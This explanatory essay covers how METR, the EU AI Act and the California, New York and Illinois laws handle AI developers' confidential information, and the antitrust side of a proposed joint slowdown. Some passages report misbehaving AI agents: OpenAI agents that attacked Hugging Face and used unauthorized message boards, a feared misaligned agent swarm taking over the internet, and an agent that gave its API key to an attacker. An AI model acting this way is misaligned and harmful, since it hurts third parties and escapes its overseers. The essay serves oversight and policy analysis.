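METR's list also includes more mundane slips. A calendar entry can appear on the display outside a meeting room, people next door can hear through a thin wall, and staff could reveal what they know by forecasting on a public prediction market. New employees practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview. METR logs slips and near misses, reviews each one, and praises people who handle information carefully. The praise is sensible because a log is useful only if people are willing to report their own mistakes.

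### Four private reports and one public one

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot in which it held non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) had set out a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages on all four.

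METR got access to the companies' most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the companies also told it how they used AI agents internally, how they monitored those agents, what incidents had occurred and some facts about their models' architecture. A rival could use much of this. For example, a company that learned how heavily Google relied on agents for research could better guess when Google's next model would be ready.

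The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement. A company could therefore keep a non-public fact out of the report, but couldn't rewrite the conclusion METR drew from it. This protects METR's judgment fairly well, but readers may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

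Neal & Leroy's account doesn't mention whether a company could withdraw after reading its private report. A company with bad results would value that right, but if it withdrew, only three companies would be left in the public report, and readers could more easily guess which of the three a statement was about.

Combining information from four companies gives each of them only limited protection. If METR reported that one company's monitoring had failed, the public would have four candidates, but each of the other three companies could rule itself out and would have only three. A statement about all the companies reveals the same fact about each one. METR said publicly, partly on the basis of architecture information, that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out, so each company learned something about the design of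 its three rivals' best models.

That was probably worth disclosing. Written reasoning is one of the main things a monitor can check, so the public has an interest in knowing whether models still need it. This information is also much less sensitive than a price or a launch date. But, as with release dates, the companies' consent would not settle the antitrust question.

The private reports carry a different risk. If METR had used Meta's report to tell Meta how far it was behind Google, METR would have been acting as a hub. Outsiders can't check whether METR left such comparisons out, because the reports are private.

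### The stolen key and the exposed database

METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents from the spring of that year. For security purposes it divides its data into four broad categories, a simpler scheme than the six confidentiality levels:

1. Published data.
2. Unpublished results and outputs from public models, and the keys that give access to those models.
3. Results and outputs from private models, hidden reasoning from any model, and the keys that give access to either.
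4. Highly sensitive business information and intellectual property, such as architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing from the third or fourth category in either incident.

The first incident began in March with a researcher who had no access to those two categories. The researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was reachable from the internet and was supposed to require a Google login. A flaw in the application, which AI had written, silently turned off the login check. For several days the server was open to anyone who found it. An attacker found it and simply asked one of the agents for its API key, a code that lets a program use a company's models and charges the use to an account.

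Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 in credits on public models. The developer had supplied the credits free, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out, so METR didn't lose that money. But the free credits were part of the reason nobody noticed. METR had no bill to check and no way to put a spending limit on the key. Heavy usage and strange error messages also seemed normal to its staff, because both are common when they test unreleased models.

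METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and told the AI company concerned. METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and made its own assessment. METR then tightened its rules on putting its data or credentials on outside machines, required a security review before researchers put applications online, and added spending alerts to keys where it could.

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally left a database open to queries through its public website for viewing test transcripts. The queries were supposed to return only public data, but a bug meant they could also return unpublished data.

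That database should have held nothing more sensitive than the second category, but it also contained some outputs from the third. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty and took the service offline. The attackers had also probed the service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any non-public data. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, identify the right files and download them without causing any error messages, which METR considers highly unlikely.

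METR had taken the service down after the initial warning, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It has since moved its public applications to a separate environment, so a mistake there can't expose internal data. It also hired a head of security, shut down old systems, made its credentials expire sooner and increased its logging of database queries.

The stolen key cost far more on paper, but the database incident is more worrying for a company that shares secrets with METR. In March the information barrier worked, because the researcher who made the mistake held no secrets. In May someone had put sensitive data on the wrong side of the barrier, where codenames and restricted permissions no longer protected it. A shared evaluator has to keep every company's data behind the barrier every time. Secure enclaves, protected parts of a computer whose contents the operator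 can't read, might reduce how much raw data an evaluator has to keep.

### Six days at OpenAI and six desks at Anthropic

METR has also worked inside companies' offices, where a company can more directly control what METR sees. In August 2026 it published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, did the work on OpenAI's premises. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

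*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI let them examine how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together during the attack. The agreement did not let them assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the company's plans to fix the problem. Nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. The investigators took no payment and did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

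OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. METR had given readers a similar assurance in 2025, when it read both the full and the redacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI models and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). A shared evaluator can usefully vouch for redactions in this way without revealing anything to rivals, as long as readers trust its judgment.

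The terms at Anthropic are more generous. CNA reports that since October 2026 six METR employees have had Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. This is the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, so METR can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may dispute in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, and compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison is slightly too favorable to Anthropic, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

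Even the highest tier excludes model architecture, which METR used among its evidence in the four-company pilot to help determine whether models could reason without leaving a written trace. An evaluator working inside a company's offices may therefore know less about a particular question than one who sends well-chosen questions from outside.

The companies' worries about secrets can also make it harder for evaluators to have candid conversations with staff. Reuters reported that one proposal was to have company employees watch evaluators as they worked. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. An employee is unlikely to report a problem in front of a colleague, so at least the interviews should be exempt from this supervision.

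### Money and goodwill

METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from the British government's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

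METR does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for use of their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they are worth more to it than product samples supplied only for testing. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably pay for many of these tokens. But it can't buy access to unreleased models, and depends entirely on the companies to provide it.

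Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The OpenAI investigation supports her. METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. It's hard to see how any evaluator in their position could avoid this.

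But METR has also criticized a company without losing access. In May 2026 it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI could automate research. METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. It wrote a second review reflecting the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but recommended that people read the original review. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This is encouraging, although METR had agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion based on other evidence. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR told a company that its most profitable model was too dangerous to use.

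Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that the alternative is no access at all, since METR has no legal power to enter a company's offices. That's a good reason for METR to accept imperfect terms, but not for the public to treat the result as a full investigation. In July METR said that a thorough inquiry into misbehaving agents would need, among other things, the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, and interviews with staff. The Decoder reports that METR expected such an inquiry to take weeks or months. The results METR published in August came from six days at OpenAI.

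On this evidence, METR's dependence on companies' goodwill affects the questions it may ask and the tone of its answers more than the answers themselves. Having several clients helps a little, because METR could lose one company's cooperation and still have work to do. But its next industry report would then have a gap, and the company that refused might be the one that most needed checking.

METR's dependence on voluntary access also gives it a strong reason to guard developers' secrets. If it leaked Google's release date to OpenAI, it could lose the trust of every developer at once. An evaluator that companies were legally required to admit could criticize them more freely, but it would need another reason to be careful, such as penalties for disclosing what it learned.

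## Public authorities as holders: the EU AI Act and US state laws

METR sees only what developers agree to show it. A public authority can order a company to hand over a document and fine it for refusing, and the law can bind the authority's officials to secrecy. The European Union went furthest with its AI Act of 2024. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws for frontier developers, but these require companies to tell the state much less.

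### What developers send to the AI Office

The AI Act's strictest rules for model developers cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing this threshold or of learning that it will, which can be long before training ends. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may therefore be the first outsider to know that a new one is coming.

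The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build products on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) describe these as tiers of disclosure, in which sensitive information goes to a narrower audience.

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. A company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

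That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, asks each company for two main documents. The first is a framework describing how the company assesses risks and decides whether to go ahead with a model. It includes an estimate of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. The second is a report on each model, due by the time the company puts the model on the market. The report contains:

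- a high-level description of the model's architecture, capabilities, training method and data
- all test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and security measures, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable
- the techniques and assets the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ in what they can do
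- discoveries that change the overall risk, such as a new architecture that makes much better use of computing power

The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim report without delay. The company keeps the detailed description of the architecture and submits it only if the AI Office asks.

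The six-month plan is close to a product roadmap. If Google and OpenAI swapped such plans, the Commission's competition officials would probably treat the exchange as unlawful without checking whether it affected customers. The AI Office has good reason to want these plans, since it can't judge whether safeguards will keep up without some idea of what developers will do next, but it ends up holding the plans of nearly every leading Western developer.

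Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The final report must explain the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident.

### Powers to demand more

The AI Office can look beyond what companies choose to write. In the European Commission's edition of the Act, *Article 91* lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint outside experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code.

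The European Commission's rules for these evaluations date from July 2026. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can include the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the computers that run the model and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators try. Unlike Anthropic's terms for METR, these rules don't exclude model architecture.

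Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert has had contracts with the developer, or with any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI would count, but they wouldn't automatically disqualify it. A rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one who fails to protect confidential information.

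The duties on developers took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. As of December 2026, it can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

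### Article 78 and what the public gets

Article 78 of the EU AI Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. An older duty in the EU treaties also forbids officials and appointed experts to disclose information about companies' business relations or costs, even after they leave the job.

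Margoni and King point out that Article 78 restricts what authorities pass on, but doesn't excuse a company from giving them information or publishing what the Act requires. They also argue that a company shouldn't make the final decision on what counts as a secret. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), a data protection case about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice held that a company could not defeat a person's right to an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. An authority or court had to see the information and weigh the company's interest against the person's. Margoni and King would apply the same procedure to AI developers, with the burden on the company to justify its claim.

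Without such a check, companies are likely to claim that too much of their information is secret. A University of Oxford Faculty of Law analysis (2025) warns that developers could obstruct the EU AI Act by treating basic facts about how a system works as proprietary.

Under the code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove "sensitive commercial information" and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they don't have to list what they removed. The AI Office has the full version, so it can notice if a company has hidden an embarrassing test result by calling it commercially sensitive, but readers of the summary can't.

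One developer's documents can also lawfully reach a rival's lawyers. Suppose the Commission investigates OpenAI and the case file includes documents from Google. OpenAI has a right to defend itself, so it receives the documents the Commission relies on, with business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for OpenAI can normally read the whole unredacted file, but may not pass any of it to OpenAI. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases.

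This is a clean team made up of outsiders, with the usual weakness that members can take what they remember to a new job. The rules don't forbid an outside expert from joining OpenAI or one of its competitors. An expert who does so during the investigation, or within three years of its end, must tell the Commission and confirm that he or she no longer has the documents. The expert also has a duty not to use what he or she remembers, but that would be very hard to enforce.

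### California's incident reports and quarterly summaries

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk.

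The state receives two kinds of confidential information. The first is incident reports, which go to the Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a developer has 15 days to report an incident, or less if someone is in imminent danger. The report can contain little more than the date, a plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

Few incidents qualify, because most of the categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that hurts nobody, such as the attack on Hugging Face, would normally count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European code sets a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is injured.

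The second is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that a company uses internally. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that large developers send these summaries every three months, though the law lets them propose another reasonable schedule. This requirement is the more unusual of the two, because a company may use its best model for months before anyone outside knows about it. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

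Neither kind of document is available under California's public-records law. In the documents that developers publish, SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. This is better for readers than the European code. But California doesn't routinely receive the full version, so its officials usually see the same redacted version as the public.

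### New York's new office and the Illinois audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Amendments brought it much closer to California's law, and the two now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York is stricter about incidents, which companies must report within 72 hours.

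MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's original bill would have let the attorney general read companies' safety protocols without redactions. The final version dropped that access and sends reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and is used to handling companies' secrets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write and enforce rules as broad, so it could ask companies for more information later.

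Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits. From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check that the developer follows the law and its own published framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as under the White House accord. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.

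The auditor can read everything reasonably necessary, including full versions of documents that the company published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible, but an auditor who can't take proper notes may struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes.

The report goes first to the company. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask to see the report, the law entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions. The law also exempts unredacted reports from public-records requests in case the state obtains one, perhaps during a lawsuit.

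The auditor and the company know what is under the redactions, but the state has to rely on what they say about it. If an official asked, the auditor could say whether the redactions hide anything important, much as METR vouched for Anthropic's, but the law doesn't require an answer. The law could easily have required the audit report to include the auditor's opinion on the redactions.

The Illinois law also doesn't stop one firm from auditing several developers. The audit report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and should probably disclose any existing work for a rival. But the law has no rules on separate teams or on auditors moving from one developer to another.

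### An unreleased model in Brussels and Sacramento

Suppose Google trains a model, uses it internally for several months and discovers that it is far better than any public model at breaking into computer systems. The table shows who would learn of this ability, assuming the model is above both thresholds.

| Stage | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training crosses the threshold | The Commission learns that the model exists, but not yet what it can do | Nobody outside Google |
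| Google uses the model internally | The AI Office may have a rough forecast from the six-month plan in an earlier model's report | A few officials at the Office of Emergency Services receive a summary of the risk |
| Google tests it before launch | Any outside evaluators Google uses | Any outside evaluators Google uses |
| Launch | The AI Office receives the full results, and the public may get a summary | The public and the state get the same summary, with possible redactions |
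| After launch | The AI Office and its experts can demand more or test the model themselves | The attorney general can seek the full records in an investigation or lawsuit |

California may learn of the danger first, because its quarterly summaries cover models that a company already uses internally. The Commission gets far more detail, but most of it arrives at launch. It could ask Google for it earlier, since it knows from the notification that the model exists.

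A rival should learn nothing in either place until Google launches the model. However, the Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk, which could reveal the model early. The Act requires the Commission to respect trade secrets when it updates the list, and the Commission would be wise to leave off any model that the developer hasn't announced.

### Leaks, records requests and other agencies

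Public authorities can reveal secrets by mistake even when they have a legal duty to protect them. In the 1970s Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the European Commission documents about the company's anticompetitive practices. During its investigation the Commission gave Roche copies of some documents, which the company used to identify him. The Swiss authorities arrested him. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality and ordered it to pay half of his losses. That duty was the forerunner of the treaty rule that now binds the AI Office.

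Hackers are a more likely problem today. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' earnings announcements before publication. The agency later alleged that traders had made at least $4.1 million using the stolen information. A set of model reports from every large developer would be at least as attractive to thieves, including foreign intelligence services. This risk is a reason to favor California's practice of collecting short summaries, since test results that developers don't send to its Office of Emergency Services can't be stolen from that office.

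Records requests are probably a smaller risk. The American state laws exempt the most sensitive reports from disclosure outright. In the EU, anyone, including a rival, can ask the Commission for a document, but the Commission can refuse if releasing it would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A journalist with a good public safety argument could sometimes get access, which seems appropriate.

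Copies sent to other agencies are harder to control. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California can pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The sender must consider the risk to trade secrets, but the law doesn't require the recipient to sign anything. California's public-records exemption can't bind a federal agency, which would have to rely on the federal exemption for confidential business information. Article 78 of the EU AI Act is stricter because it binds everyone who applies the Act, but it allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality agreement.

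### When the authority is also a customer or a sponsor

Some of the agencies that could receive these reports belong to governments that buy AI. If a federal purchasing officer learned from an incident report that OpenAI's next model had problems, he could use this to bargain for a lower price or give the contract to Google. OpenAI would then lose business because it obeyed a reporting law, even though no secret had reached a rival. Companies that expect this will write reports that reveal as little as possible.

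The Commission has a different conflict of interest, because its AI Office both enforces the Act and promotes European AI, while most of the developers whose secrets it holds are American. Officials who have read the six-month plans of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would know which kinds of research European companies should fund next, and could act on this knowledge without disclosing anything.

Rules limiting how authorities use information help only partly. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use information from a Commission competition inquiry as evidence for other purposes. But it added that they did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could treat the information as a reason to open their own investigation. It is safer to keep the people who read model reports away from decisions on purchases and subsidies, including for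 a period after they change jobs. Neither Article 78 nor SB 53 expressly requires this.

### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

The US Supreme Court has considered a case in which a regulator openly used one company's secrets to help another. Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell pesticides, and had spent more than $23 million producing them. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to rely on such data when it considered a competitor's application. The competitor usually had to offer compensation, and an arbitrator set the amount if the two companies couldn't agree. The agency could also make much of the data public.

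A competitor could benefit without seeing Monsanto's files, because it no longer had to repeat the tests. Monsanto argued that the government had taken its property, which the Constitution allows only for public use and with just compensation.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court agreed that trade secrets can be property in this sense. Whether the government had taken them depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed them over:

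- **Before October 22, 1972**, the law made no clear promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim.
- **From then until September 30, 1978**, the law promised that the agency would not disclose trade secrets or use them for another applicant without permission. Breaking that promise could be a taking, if arbitration didn't fully compensate Monsanto.
- **From October 1, 1978**, Monsanto knew in advance how the agency could use its data, and chose to submit it in return for permission to sell. It had no claim.

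The Court also accepted that helping competitors could be a public use, since Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. It refused to block the scheme, so a company whose data the government had taken could ask for money but could not get its secret back.

An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position. If Google's confidential tests showed that a safeguard works, the regulator might let Meta use it without testing it again. Meta would learn nothing about Google's model but would save months of work. This could be good policy, because repeating the tests would make nobody safer. But it would also give Google a reason to wait for another company to pay for the next tests.

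After *Monsanto*, an American company's protection depends heavily on the wording of the law in force when it files its report. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, and it lists the authorities that may receive the incident reports. It is much less specific about what officials may do with the information. A developer would have little ground to object if California sent an incident report to the federal government, since the law allows this, but it would have a much stronger case if the state gave the report to a rival.

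The argument that a company agreed to the terms is weaker for AI than for pesticides, because none of the three states gives developers a license in return for their reports. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state their ingredient lists and let the state publish them. The court reasoned that permission to keep selling cigarettes was not enough of a benefit to justify taking the secrets.

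### Why a duty to report is not an agreement

If Anthropic and OpenAI each send California a quarterly summary, that isn't an agreement between them, because the law requires each to report even if the other refuses. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), when landlords argued that a city's rent limits amounted to price fixing. The Court held that a restraint imposed by a government alone doesn't become an agreement just because everyone has to obey it. EU law similarly exempts companies when the law leaves them no choice, but not when they keep some freedom to compete.

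That protection ends when companies do more than the law requires. Signatories of the European code meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The code also lets companies base their forecasts of more dangerous models on estimates they produce jointly with other developers. It would be safer for an independent body to collect the estimates and publish only a wide range, though with so few developers even this might not be enough.

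Officials could also become a hub without meaning to, for example by telling Meta that "the others" have stopped using a certain training method. Article 78 forbids disclosing any one company's secrets, but an official could easily make a vague comment about the industry, and it would be hard to prove that they had.

The reporting laws also give rivals little information about each other's compliance, which matters if a company will follow a burdensome rule only when its competitors do. Google can't find out from the AI Office whether OpenAI reported honestly on its model, and Anthropic can't use California's confidential summaries to confirm that xAI tested its internal models. Published fines would reveal violations, but probably years later, and a company that hasn't been fined might simply not have been investigated.

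The United States also has no federal law that could fill the gap. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote in November 2026 that bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, incident reports and evaluations before release, but that none had become law. For now, the authority in Brussels has the clearest legal right to inspect American frontier models. It can check whether each company manages its own risks, but the AI Act sets no common limit on how fast the companies may develop AI.

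## The proposal to slow AI development together under a shared auditor

On September 12, 2026, the head of Anthropic proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers slow down together. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face also made him fear that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

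### From a plan for companies to a plan for Congress

Amodei's plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
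3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

The second step is the one that troubles antitrust lawyers. It depends on the first, because few companies would trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone inside that company could check it.

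Even in September, Amodei thought regulation would work best because it would bind all American frontier developers, including those that refused to cooperate, according to quotes in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

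*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) focuses on legislation. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the new law. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

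This change matters for competition law because obeying a statute is not an agreement among rivals. Congress hasn't passed such a statute, so for now any joint slowdown would depend on the companies' own promises.

### What a checker would need to know

Holland & Knight say developers might agree to limit the computation they use for training, the nature and structure of their training runs, and their use of AI to improve AI.

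An auditor would have to calculate the computation used in training from several facts that companies keep secret. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. To confirm the total, the auditor needs to know the number and type of chips, how efficiently the company uses them and how long the run lasted. It also needs to know about every other data center the company owns or rents, because a hidden run elsewhere would defeat the limit.

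In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train its Claude models have typically been too high. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A rival that believed the estimates would have overestimated the computing power it needed to catch up. With exact figures for each model, the rival could correct that mistake and compare the figures with the models' performance to judge how good Anthropic's training methods are.

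Kaplan's figures also cast doubt on whether the limit would work. A cap of 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California's law uses, would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, so companies could keep improving their models without exceeding a cap. Amodei conceded that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express.

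A rule on the structure of training runs might require a company to stop partway through and test the model, or forbid a certain kind of training. OpenAI took such a step on its own after the July attack, when it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. To check such a rule, an auditor would need to see the stages of training, the tasks in each stage and what the company rewards, which together are close to a complete recipe. A rival could copy the recipe and use the timetable to guess when the model would be ready.

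The use of AI to improve AI is the hardest of the three to check from outside. Amodei's model for a speed limit was SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Someone inside the company would have to find out how many AI agents work on research, how much computing power they use, what they do without human approval and how much they speed up the work. A rival with that last figure could forecast how quickly the company's models will improve.

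A waiting period would be easier to check. The auditor would need to know the day a stronger model became available inside the company and the day the company began using it to help build the next one. The auditor could then tell outsiders only that the company had waited long enough. But the company would have to tell the auditor about each much stronger model almost as soon as it existed.

Developers could also agree on a permission standard, a rule that sets out what a developer must show before it may train, use internally or release a model. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate must pass alignment checks before the company develops it further or deploys it. An auditor could apply this rule without knowing how many chips the company has, but the result would reveal what the model can do.

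### Three ways to arrange a pause

Felstead analyzes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a failed test sets off a pause across the industry:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and doesn't publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same.
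4. Researchers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work once they meet certain safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on what the developers promise. If each decides for itself under public pressure, without promising anything, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk, but there may be no pause either. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls the 2023 open letter calling for every laboratory to stop training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

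Keeping a voluntary promise can also create an agreement between rivals. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks OpenAI could probably stop competing on its own without violating Section 1. Assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent, and the two companies might then have an unlawful agreement to limit output.

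In the second design, developers sign a contract with one another, promising to hire a third party to run the tests, to notify the others when a model fails, and to pause. The contract gives each developer more reason to believe that the others will stop, but it is also a written promise among competitors to supply less. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would find it illegal per se.

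The third design replaces the direct pact between developers with separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor. Each developer promises the auditor that it will pause if its own model fails, and that it will also pause if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct pact but warns that the second promise may still work like a coordinated limit on output, because one company's failure stops another's work.

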